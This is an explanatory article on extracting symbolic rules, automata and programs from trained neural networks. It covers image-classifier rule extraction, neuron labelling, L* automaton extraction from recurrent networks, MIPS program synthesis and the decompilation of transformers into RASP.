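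The score measures how much of the highlighted region lies on an object, but not how much of the object the region covers. A filter that responds only to the corner of a headboard would therefore score highly for "bed" if the annotators marked the headboard as part of the bed.

To test the labels, Padalkar and colleagues took images that the rules had classified correctly and checked by eye whether the highlighted region contained at least one object named in the label. Wider margins inevitably improved the results, because a label with more names is more likely to include a correct one. The test also considered only conditions that were true in a successful classification, so it could not detect a "bed" filter that stayed off for many beds.

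### How well the rules match the network

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on VGG16, a widely used CNN, with photographs of scenes and of German traffic signs. Each cell in the last three columns gives accuracy and fidelity in percent, then the total number of conditions in the rules, which the paper reports instead of the number of rules. The ERIC figures come from that system's own papers because its code is proprietary.

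| Task | Network accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97 | 89 / 89 / 52 | 92 / 93 / 28 | 92 / 93 / 12 |
| The same plus kitchen | 94 | 81 / 82 / 118 | 84 / 85 / 49 | 86 / 87 / 16 |
| Five kinds of room | 85 | 63 / 65 / 171 | 64 / 67 / 131 | 67 / 70 / 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 36 / 39 / 208 | 42 / 46 / 131 | 44 / 49 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 73 / 73 / 626 | 75 / 75 / 418 | 85 / 85 / 99 |

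With two classes, the rules describe the network reasonably well. With ten kinds of room, their predictions differ from the network's on more than half of the images, so an explanation read from them would usually be wrong. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to reducing each filter to on or off, which loses more information as more classes require more filters.

Elite BackProp, a training method by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, reduces this loss by changing the network, so the shorter rules describe the retrained network rather than the original. During training it strengthens the few filters most likely to activate for each class and suppresses the others. Across seven tasks, the average number of conditions fell from 120 to 36, while average fidelity rose from 78% to 80%. On traffic signs, fidelity rose much more but also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation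 of 13 percentage points.

Later work has also concentrated on training. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reduces responses to on or off during training rather than afterwards, so that the network can adapt. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) instead places a decision tree on top of the convolutional layers, and each branch tests a weighted sum of a few features. The strength of a response can then affect the decision, but such a condition is harder to put into words than "there is a bed".

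### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, 196 in the model discussed here, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers then repeatedly mix information between all the patches, rather than using filters to scan the image for local patterns. An extra list, which belongs to no patch, summarizes the whole image for classification.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the final classification layer with 128 new neurons that receive this summary. Training encourages images of the same class to produce similar activations, pushes every activation towards 0 or 1, and keeps most neurons off. Rounding the activations then loses little information, and FOLD-SE-M can learn rules from the rounded values as before.

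For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules were enough for 99% accuracy:

1. The scene is a bedroom if "bed1" is on.
2. Otherwise, it is a bathroom if "water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1" is off.
3. Otherwise, it is a kitchen if "refrigerator2" is on.

A person who read the bathroom rule alone would misunderstand it, because it applies only to images that rule 1 did not match. In effect, it means "no bed and no kitchen equipment".

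On ten kinds of room, an average of about 10 rules with 14 conditions reached 94% accuracy, compared with 76% for a standard vision transformer. The rules therefore can't be a faithful description of the standard transformer. Given the gap in accuracy, the two must disagree on at least 18% of images, so the rules' fidelity to the transformer is at most 82%. The improvement probably comes more from the new training objectives than from the rules.

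The new neurons may represent whole classes rather than objects, because the number of rules roughly matches the number of classes. Two classes produced two rules, ten produced about ten, and 43 traffic signs produced 43, which used 44 different neurons. Training also encourages each neuron to respond mainly to one class. "Bed1" may therefore mean something close to "bedroom", and rule 1 would then merely repeat the network's conclusion. The labelling procedure can't easily separate the two meanings, because the largest object in a bedroom is usually a bed.

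Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of the labels are misleading. The "bed" neuron responded consistently to beds in bedroom images, but the other two neurons in the three rules responded to mixed features. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks spread each concept over many neurons.

### The layers that resist

All these methods read a layer at or near the end of the network, and an earlier result suggests why. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, the 2020 study of M-of-N rules from the previous section, Odense and Garcez searched for rules that describe each layer in terms of its inputs. They scored the rules on error and complexity, because a long enough rule can imitate almost anything.

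For the final layer, which turns activations into class probabilities, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 neurons were often more than 99% accurate. But rules for the internal layers were seldom both short and accurate. Odense and Garcez concluded that rule extraction can explain parts of a network but may be impractical as a general way of explaining its internal logic.

This may also help explain NeSyFOLD's low fidelity on larger tasks. A standard VGG16 has two hidden layers between its last convolutional layer and its output layer, and the rules have to replace both hidden layers and the output layer. NeuroLogic read only the layer directly before the output of ResNet-50, and it kept most of that network's accuracy over far more classes.

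### Concept induction

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) deal only with naming neurons in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They trained a ResNet50V2 network to recognise ten kinds of scene, with 86% accuracy on validation images, and tried to label each of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. Their method, concept induction, searches for a description that fits the images that activate a neuron and excludes the images that don't.

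For each neuron, the positive examples are images that produce at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples are those that produce at most 20%. Annotations list the objects in every image. The method connects these objects to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, which supplies more general terms as well as the annotators' own words. Candidate descriptions receive a coverage score:

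coverage = (positive examples that fit + negative examples that don't fit) / (all examples)

Coverage can be misleadingly high when negative examples far outnumber positive ones, as they do here. With 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 99%. One neuron got the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 99.9%, but when Dalal and colleagues collected new pictures of paper towels and jars, none activated it. NeuroLogic's purity score avoids this problem.

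The best part of the method is that it tests each label on new pictures. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and confirmed the label if at least 80% of the resulting pictures activated the neuron. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 pictures (88.7%) did. They then used a further set of pictures to test whether the neuron's activations were significantly higher for its label than for other labels.

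Researchers compared concept induction with two other sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect chooses labels from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. GPT-4, a large language model, produced labels only from lists of the objects in the images.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels among these | Neurons that passed the further test |
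|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

Of the 64 neurons, 50 responded to at least one image, and concept induction found a confirmed label for 20 of those. GPT-4 succeeded with more neurons, and people in a separate study found its labels easier to understand. Dalal and colleagues still prefer concept induction because its labels are more varied and a person can trace the logical steps that lead to each one.

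Rules explain more when the labels in them are varied. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "Bathroom" and "Bedroom", repeat the names of the scenes that the network was trained to recognise. A rule like "if bathroom, then bathroom" explains nothing, but "if shower stall and cistern, then bathroom" might. The comparison is weak evidence about the best labels that AI models could now provide, because GPT-4 is an old model and never saw the pictures.

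### How specific are the labels?

A confirmed label can still be a poor guide to what a neuron's activation means, because the 80% test counts only pictures that match the label. The crosswalk neuron also responded to 28.9% of the pictures collected for other labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 street scenes contain a crosswalk. The neuron would respond to about 89 of these and about 260 of the others, so only about a quarter of its responses would be to scenes with a crosswalk.

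The neuron labelled "central reservation" (the strip that divides a main road) is much worse. It responded to 95.5% of matching pictures and 85% of the rest. By the same calculation, 11% of the scenes that activate it would contain a central reservation, barely more than the 10% assumed for all scenes.

These figures count any activation above zero. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but can also miss more real examples. With the threshold set at 40% of its maximum activation, the "central reservation" neuron responded to only 19.7% of other pictures.

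Combining neurons is another remedy, and it suits rules because a rule can join conditions with "and". One neuron labelled "skyscraper" responded to 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of other pictures. Requiring four skyscraper neurons to be on together reduced these figures to 80.6% and 13.1%. Dalal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on all 64 activations at once. These detected the proposed concepts with about 92% average accuracy, even though many of the same labels had failed for a single neuron, so the layer as a whole contains more nameable information than its neurons do separately.

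### What a wrong name does to a rule

Changing a neuron's label doesn't change what a rule predicts, because the rule uses only the neuron's on/off value. Renaming "bed" to "giraffe" throughout NeSyFOLD's rules would leave their accuracy and fidelity the same, so high scores on these measures are not evidence that the names are right.

Padalkar and colleagues suggest that experts could inspect the rules for signs of bias, and that users could add a class without retraining the network by writing a rule such as "beach if sand and water". Both uses depend on the filters being labeled correctly. If the "sand" filter responds to any pale, flat surface, the new rule will also classify a frozen lake as a beach whenever the "water" filter is on.

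Partial labels cause particular trouble in negative conditions. The crosswalk neuron stayed off for 21 of the 186 crosswalk pictures, so a rule that contained "no crosswalk" would wrongly treat that condition as true for 11% of them. Errors also accumulate in longer rules. If each of three labels is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

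Sometimes several labels for the same neuron pass the same test. Concept induction labelled one neuron "night table", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dresser" and GPT-4 labelled it "Bedroom". The neuron responded to 90% of the night table pictures, 95% of the dresser pictures and 98% of the bedroom pictures, so all three labels passed. A rule built on this neuron could read "bedroom if there is a night table", "bedroom if there is a dresser" or the circular "bedroom if it is a bedroom".

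More photographs of the same kind would not show what the neuron responds to, because night tables and dressers usually appear in bedrooms. It could help to edit the night table out of a bedroom photograph and check whether the neuron switches off, then do the same with the dresser. NeuroLogic's masking step intervenes in this way, but the labels in NeSyFOLD and concept induction are based only on observation.

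## Why do recurrent networks yield automata and short programs?

Rules about images depend on finding the right name for each filter. Networks that read strings of symbols avoid much of this problem, because the symbols already have names. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and stores whatever it needs from the earlier symbols in a list of activations, called the hidden state. Two functions define it:

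new state = f(old state, next symbol)
output = g(state)

A finite automaton has the same form as a recurrent network, but its list of states is fixed. The network's hidden state consists of real numbers and could be different after every string.

The XOR network from the first section becomes recurrent if its output goes back in as its first input. Call the state s, start it at 0, and let x be the next symbol:

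new s = ReLU(s + x) − 2 · ReLU(s + x − 1)

The output is "odd" if s is at least 0.5 and "even" otherwise. Each 1 in the string switches s between 0 and 1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The network therefore computes parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). It matches the two-state automaton from the first section, with s = 0 and s = 1 as the two states.

Trained weights are rarely so exact. Suppose training had produced 1.9 instead of 2. As the network reads a row of 1s, the state becomes 1, then 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and 0.837, and the high and low values both approach 0.526. The output is right for every string with fewer than 30 ones. After the thirtieth, the state is 0.504, so the network outputs "odd", as it does for every longer string of 1s. On strings of up to 20 symbols, the network would have perfect accuracy and the two-state automaton would have perfect fidelity. But the smallest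 automaton that matches this network on all strings has 30 states, because it has to count the first 29 ones.

A small automaton can describe a network only if the network's hidden states form clusters and each symbol moves a whole cluster into a single cluster. Casey's 1996 proof gives a theoretical reason to expect clusters. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) recounts the result, which is that a recurrent network can robustly learn a regular language (a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises) only by organising its hidden states to match that automaton.

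### Clustering the hidden states

The basic extraction procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group similar hidden states. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.
3. For each group, record the output and the group that each symbol leads to.
4. Minimise the automaton by merging groups that behave identically on every continuation.

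Suppose this procedure finds three groups in a parity network:

| Group | Output | Next group after 0 | Next group after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | A | B |
| B | odd | C | A |
| C | odd | C | A |

B and C have the same output and lead to the same groups, so they merge, which leaves the two-state automaton.

The second step is the difficult one. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided each neuron's range into equal intervals, so that every combination of intervals formed a box, and used one hidden state from each box to determine where the box led. With two intervals per neuron, 8 neurons give 256 boxes, but 50 neurons give more than a quadrillion. Clustering algorithms such as k-means, which sorts points around k centres, produce far fewer groups. However, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) points out that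 both approaches fix the groups before extraction begins. If a group mixes hidden states that should lead to different places, neither approach can detect or repair the mistake.

### Learning from queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues start with a single group and split it only when they have evidence that it is too coarse. Their method uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for reconstructing an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a string that the two automata classify differently.

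For parity, L* first finds that the empty string is even and "1" is odd, so it needs at least two states. It then tries one more symbol from each state. "0" and "11" are even and "10" is odd, so no new state seems necessary, and L* proposes the two-state automaton, which is correct for the exact network. For the network with the weight of 1.9, a complete answer to the equivalence query would include a counterexample such as thirty 1s in a row, and L* would keep adding states until it had all 30.

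Running the network answers membership queries, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by building a second, rougher automaton from groups of hidden states and comparing it with the one L* has proposed. When the two automata classify a string differently, they run the network on that string. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If it is right, the group of hidden states was too coarse, and they use a support vector machine to split it in two.

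Every counterexample found this way is genuine, and every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings. But the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network, so the method doesn't prove the extraction correct. The method would count as mixed in the 1995 taxonomy, since the hidden states guide the search for counterexamples but L* builds the automaton from the network's outputs.

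The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages such as "no three 0s in a row", in under two seconds each. In a harder test, published in 2024 in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, the same researchers trained six networks on each of 30 randomly generated automata. The table shows averages for one type of network, the LSTM, which has extra memory cells controlled by gates, on automata with ten states and an alphabet of three symbols. Agreement is how often the extracted automaton matched the network on random strings of 1,000 symbols. Coverage is the share of those strings for which the extracted automaton had all the necessary transitions.

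| Hidden units per layer | Network accuracy | L*: states, agreement | Equal intervals: states, coverage | k-means: states, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 68, 88% | 77,538, 31% | 6, 67% |
| 100 | 99% | 23, 99% | 83,402, 2% | 12, 74% |
| 500 | 100% | 10, 100% | 64,720, 0% | 12, 89% |

The automata built from equal intervals were nearly always right about the strings they covered, but after 500 seconds they still covered few or none of the long strings. K-means did better on GRUs, another type of gated network. Its automata matched the GRUs almost perfectly when the original automaton had only five states.

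In the L* column, the automaton shrinks as the network becomes more accurate, although the correct automaton has ten states in every row. The parity network with the wrong weight behaved the same way. Imperfect learning adds distinctions that the task doesn't need, and a faithful automaton has to include them.

These extra distinctions can expose errors that ordinary testing misses. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extraction worked well for finding mistakes but failed as an explanation, since the last automaton had 134 states and its accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

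Weiss and colleagues also tried balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton can recognise in full because it requires counting without limit. Each automaton that L* produced was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, up to eight. When they searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached a depth of only two or three.

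### Weighted automata and large alphabets

A standard automaton only accepts or rejects a string, but many recurrent networks output a number, such as how positive a review is. A weighted automaton can describe these networks. It keeps a row of numbers, one for each state, rather than being in one state at a time, and each symbol it reads multiplies the row by that symbol's matrix. For example, suppose the row starts as (1, 0), the symbol 0 leaves it unchanged, and the symbol 1 adds the first number to the second. After three 1s the row is (1, 3). If the output is the second number, this two-state weighted automaton counts 1s without limit, which no ordinary finite automaton can do.

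Okudono, Waga and colleagues extended the L* approach to weighted automata in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019). They searched for counterexamples by fitting a function that predicts the automaton's row of numbers from the network's hidden state. If the prediction is poor for some string, the automaton probably misses a distinction that the network makes. The extracted automata approximated the networks accurately and ran about 1,300 times faster. However, most of these networks had learned from randomly generated weighted automata, so a good match was possible from the start.

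Natural language poses a different difficulty because its symbols are words, and there are thousands of them. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dataset of 205,927 words, 20,317 of them distinct, and estimates that the median word occurs only about twice. An automaton must specify where each word leads from every state, but a typical word in this dataset occurs in at most two states. Wei and colleagues fill the gaps by copying transitions from states with similar outputs and by assuming that a word sometimes changes nothing. This makes the automaton more accurate, but many of its transitions are then guesses about the network rather than observations.

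Numerical inputs make the alphabet infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles this by labelling transitions with intervals, such as "any number from 0 to 10". The method builds a tree from recorded runs of the network, then merges nodes whose hidden states point in similar directions and whose outputs agree. Slimi and colleagues tested it on versions of the Tomita grammars that replace the two symbols with positive and negative numbers, so only a number's sign matters. The extracted automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on every test string. However, the user has to divide the numbers into classes beforehand, and if the division is too coarse, the method can't describe the network faithfully.

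### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

A reader may learn very little from an automaton with a thousand states, even if it is accurate. If those states stand for the integers from 0 to 999, one line of code, such as "add the next number to the total", can replace thousands of transitions. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated this conversion with a system called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), as a first step towards replacing learned algorithms with programs that people can verify.

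MIPS first trains its own network, as small as possible. The functions f and g are small feed-forward networks, and five numbers describe the design: the length of the hidden state and the width and depth of each function. There are about 75 million combinations. MIPS orders them from shallow to deep and tries them in widening steps until a network reaches 100% accuracy on test data. It then searches back for the earliest design that also succeeds. For tasks where the output is the element k places back in a list, the smallest network had a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, just enough to store the current element and the k before it.

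Even a minimal network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Consider a network that keeps a running total with the update "new s = s + 3x" and the output s/3. Storing one third of s instead gives "new s = s + x" and the output s, which is much easier to read and behaves identically. With several hidden numbers, the same trick works for any invertible matrix A: if A multiplies the hidden state, changes to the weights can cancel the effect. MIPS uses this freedom in five steps, always in the same order:

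1. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next calculation more stable.
2. Jordan normal form separates the hidden numbers so that they affect one another as little as possible.
3. A Toeplitz transformation simplifies the weights on the inputs.
4. De-biasing removes constants that another constant can absorb.
5. Quantisation rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

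MIPS next has to turn the hidden states into bits or integers. Adding two binary numbers illustrates the first case. The usual method works from the lowest digit upwards and adds the two current digits to the carry from the previous step:

| Two digits plus carry | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states from a network trained on this task, the points formed four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram, one for each combination of output bit and carry.

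MIPS receives no information about what the clusters mean. Four clusters can represent two bits, so its Boolean autoencoder tries all 24 ways of assigning 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. This exhaustive search works only for a few bits, because three bits have 40,320 assignments and four have about 21 trillion.

The integer autoencoder looks for hidden states that are evenly spaced, possibly with gaps. Suppose a single hidden neuron takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, whose greatest common divisor is 1.5. Each value is therefore 1.5 times an integer plus 0.2, and the integers are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 would have been stored as 4.7, but it didn't occur in the data. In more dimensions the points form a lattice, often a skewed one, and MIPS compares the volumes of its cells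 instead of the distances between points. Real activations are noisy, so the method accepts remainders close to zero.

Once every hidden state is a set of bits or integers, lookup tables can describe f and g completely. The last step, symbolic regression, searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table. MIPS can always write a Boolean function in disjunctive normal form, and if only the number of true inputs matters, it also writes the function in terms of their sum. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and then every expression of up to six symbols. In the addition example, the output bit is 1 when the sum of the three inputs is odd, and the carry is 1 when at least two of them are 1, which is an M-of-N rule. MIPS puts the formulas into a Python template that loops over the input.

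The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), reports a proof, written with the verification tool Dafny, that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This is a much stronger result than a high test score, but it applies only to the program. The network could still drift on very long numbers, as the parity network with the weight of 1.9 does, so getting the guarantee requires running the program instead of the network.

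### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of bits or integers, and it produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. They had excluded every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so it was extraction that failed on the other 30, even though the networks were small and trained for the purpose.

They also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model in January 2024. It solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so this comparison is now only of historical interest. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-element lists per task and had three attempts, whereas each MIPS network trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. Moreover, only MIPS was meant to show how a trained network solves a task. A language model can write a correct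 program from examples without revealing anything about that.

*Opening the AI Black Box* identifies two main causes of failure. In some networks, such as one trained on a task about the differences between absolute values, noise or non-linearity distorted the lattice, so the lookup table had a few wrong integers. A person could guess the intended formula from such a table, but MIPS requires a formula that fits every entry. Other networks, such as those trained to find the majority in a list, used continuous quantities in their hidden state. MIPS can't represent these because it treats every network as a finite-state machine. More tolerant fitting or better training might help with the first problem, but the second would require a different kind of description.

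### How an automaton forms during training

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to behave like an automaton. If the training strings have at most ten symbols, a network could memorise the answer for each one and fail on longer strings without any penalty. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) investigated why this doesn't always happen. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU neurons on the parity of all strings up to length ten, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the data. They gave the automaton one state for each distinct hidden state that the strings produced.

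At first the automaton had few states, and their outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate branch for every string, which amounts to memorisation. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state and the automaton was finite. Errors then fell suddenly on strings of all lengths. The network stayed correct on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training.

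Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by the continuity of the network. "11" and "0000" both contain an even number of 1s, so they need the same output now and after any continuation. If the network is right about one and wrong about the other, moving the latter's hidden state towards the former's brings its outputs closer to the correct ones. Training changes the weights to reduce the error, so it tends to draw such pairs together. "1" and "11" need different outputs, so their hidden states stay apart. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on all future outputs, which fits this account well.

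Their mathematical model also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. When they varied both, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols went from chance (50%) to 100% across a sharp boundary. Two networks could therefore both score perfectly in training while only one contained a finite automaton.

Some pairs that could have merged did not, so the final automaton still had many redundant states, which minimisation reduced to the expected two. This is a reason to be careful about reading meaning into individual hidden states. Two clusters may look different inside the network but have exactly the same function, like groups B and C in the earlier table.

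### The conditions for success

Extraction works best when the inputs are discrete, the network uses few distinct states, and it has learned its task almost perfectly. With discrete inputs, a researcher can test every symbol from every state, whereas arbitrary real-valued inputs must first be divided into classes. The number of states matters because a finite automaton can still be too large to be useful. Any recurrent network with limited numerical precision is a finite automaton, but *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) puts its size at 2^(kD) states for D hidden numbers of k bits each. Extraction is useful when training leaves all but a handful of these states unused or equivalent.

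Training can be designed to encourage this. Ginn and colleagues counteracted drift by penalizing the network for magnifying small differences between hidden states. They also chose simple recurrent networks over LSTMs, whose memory cells make automata harder to extract. They wanted to build transducers, which are automata that produce output symbols as they read, for real language data. One task was to put a verb into the form specified by grammatical tags, such as changing "run" to "runs".

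The extracted transducer was 86.5% accurate on word forms in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, the same as a handwritten one. An expert needs about forty hours to write such a transducer. But the extracted one was harder to read, because it had 280 states and the handwritten one had 30. The accuracy figures measure correct answers rather than fidelity to the network, and they come from networks that Ginn and colleagues had designed for extraction.

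The method did much worse at converting spelling to pronunciation, with accuracies from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. Ginn and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right is one cause. In English, the next letter determines whether "c" sounds like "k", as in "cat", or like "s", as in "cent". A network that reads from left to right is in the same hidden state when it reaches the "c" in both words, so clustering those states cannot determine which sound the extracted transducer should produce.

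## Can a trained transformer be turned back into a program?

A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each symbol in the input and updates each list using information from other positions. Unlike a recurrent network, it has no single hidden state that corresponds to the current state of an automaton.

Researchers have still extracted automata from transformers. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) covers encoder-only transformers, in which each position can attend to the positions before and after it. The method first models the network as a machine that moves between continuous states as it reads symbols one at a time. It then uses L*, the query-based algorithm from the previous section, to reduce this machine to a finite automaton. The paper acknowledges that the moves between states are only a simulation, since a transformer processes all the symbols at once.

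An automaton of this kind can show which strings a transformer accepts, but it reveals little about how the transformer computes its answer. It may also be far too large to read. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves that some small transformers are equivalent only to enormous automata. Describing how a transformer computes requires operations that resemble its own.

### How a transformer computes

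A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Each position starts with the sum of two lists of numbers, one for the token and one for its place in the sequence. Every later part of the network computes a result from this sum and adds it back. The running total, called the residual stream, is therefore always a sum of contributions from known sources.

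Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a score for each pair of positions by comparing a "query" from the position that needs information with a "key" from a position that might supply it. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all available positions)

The head then adds a weighted average of the information at those positions to the stream. If three positions score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. If they score 10,000, 0 and 0, the first gets practically all the weight, so the head acts as an exact lookup.

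Between the attention steps, a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, processes each position separately. At the end, the transformer converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. In models built like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, attention at each position can use information only from that position and earlier ones.

### RASP and compiled transformers

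Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had developed the L* method for recurrent networks, introduced the programming language RASP in 2021. A RASP program starts with the tokens and their position numbers. It can select positions that meet a condition, aggregate their values, and apply a function at each position separately. To reverse a string of length n, for example, the program selects position n − 1 − i for each position i and copies its token to position i.

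A transformer that performs the same task does not necessarily work this way. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues compared their programs with the attention patterns of trained transformers and found varying degrees of similarity, with only a partial match for reversing a string.

Converting a program into a transformer is easier than the reverse. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers already know how the compiled networks work, so they can test interpretability tools on them before using the tools on unknown networks. Lindner and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever compile a full language model.

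A compiler that turns programs into transformers can also help train a model to do the reverse. Such a model needs many examples of weights paired with programs, and nobody has a large collection of trained transformers whose programs are known. The blog post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that these pairs can be made by starting with the programs. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a network to recover each program from the compiled weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

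This result applies only to compiled transformers, which are unusually orderly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use only hard attention, meaning exact lookups, and translates them further to obtain weights like those training produces. There is little reason to expect a decompiler that learned from compiled weights to work on trained ones.

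### D-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from transformers that they had trained by standard methods. Others, such as Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, redesign the transformer to make extraction easier. Huang and colleagues instead adapted the language to the transformer. Their dialect, Decompiled RASP or D-RASP, uses softmax weights where earlier versions of RASP did not, and has four operations:

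| Operation | What it does | Corresponding part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | scores pairs of positions | comparison of queries and keys |
| aggregate | averages a variable over positions, using those scores | the rest of the attention head |
| element-wise operation | applies a function at each position | MLP |
| project | turns a variable into logits | output layer |

Every program starts with two variables, "token" and "pos". At each position, "token" is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the others. The variable "pos" does the same for positions. Averaging "token" over a string gives each token's share of the string, so each entry still has a clear meaning, unlike the individual numbers in the residual stream. This largely solves the grounding problem that made image rules so hard to interpret.

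### An exact translation with 16 million lines

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. In the first layer, the stream at each position is a token part plus a position part. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and expanding the product gives four terms:

(token + pos) × (token + pos) = token × token + token × pos + pos × token + pos × pos

Each term becomes a select line. Two aggregate lines then average the token information and the position information. A transformer with one layer, one head, an MLP and an output layer becomes a 13-line program. The same expansion works in later layers, where the residual stream has more parts.

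Layer normalisation is an obstacle. Before each part of the network reads the stream, this step subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the contributions together, so the result no longer splits neatly into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing the division with multiplication by a fixed number barely changes the output. They were encouraged by an earlier finding that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance.

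Under this assumption, they prove that every GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program that gives the same output on every input and can be computed directly from the weights. The proof doesn't show that a particular trained network satisfies the assumption. To test this, they train the fixed multipliers to match the original outputs as closely as possible, then measure how often the two versions agree.

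The translated program is usually far too long to read. In a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, each head creates a new version of every existing variable, so the four heads in a layer multiply the number of variables by five. If the MLP handles each variable separately, it then doubles that number. The two initial variables therefore become 20 after the first layer, 200 after the second, 2,000 after the third and 20,000 after the fourth. In the last layer, each head compares every pair of the 2,000 variables it receives. These comparisons take 4 × 2,000² = 16 million select lines, out of 16,201,616 lines in the whole program.

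### Pruning and simplifying

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by intervening on the network. They put a gate on each connection, and closing a gate replaces the connection's information with a constant that is the same for every input and position. They train the gates and constants together, penalizing open gates and changes to the network's output probabilities.

The method prunes in stages, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. It first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs. It then splits the remaining connections into separate paths, prunes those, and finally prunes individual pairs of queries and keys.

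Learned constants change the output less than the zeros used in simple ablation, because they are trained to change it as little as possible. But they also mean that the program comes partly from this added training and not only from the original transformer. The same applies to the MLPs, because the method usually replaces multi-input MLPs with new single-input networks trained to have the same effect.

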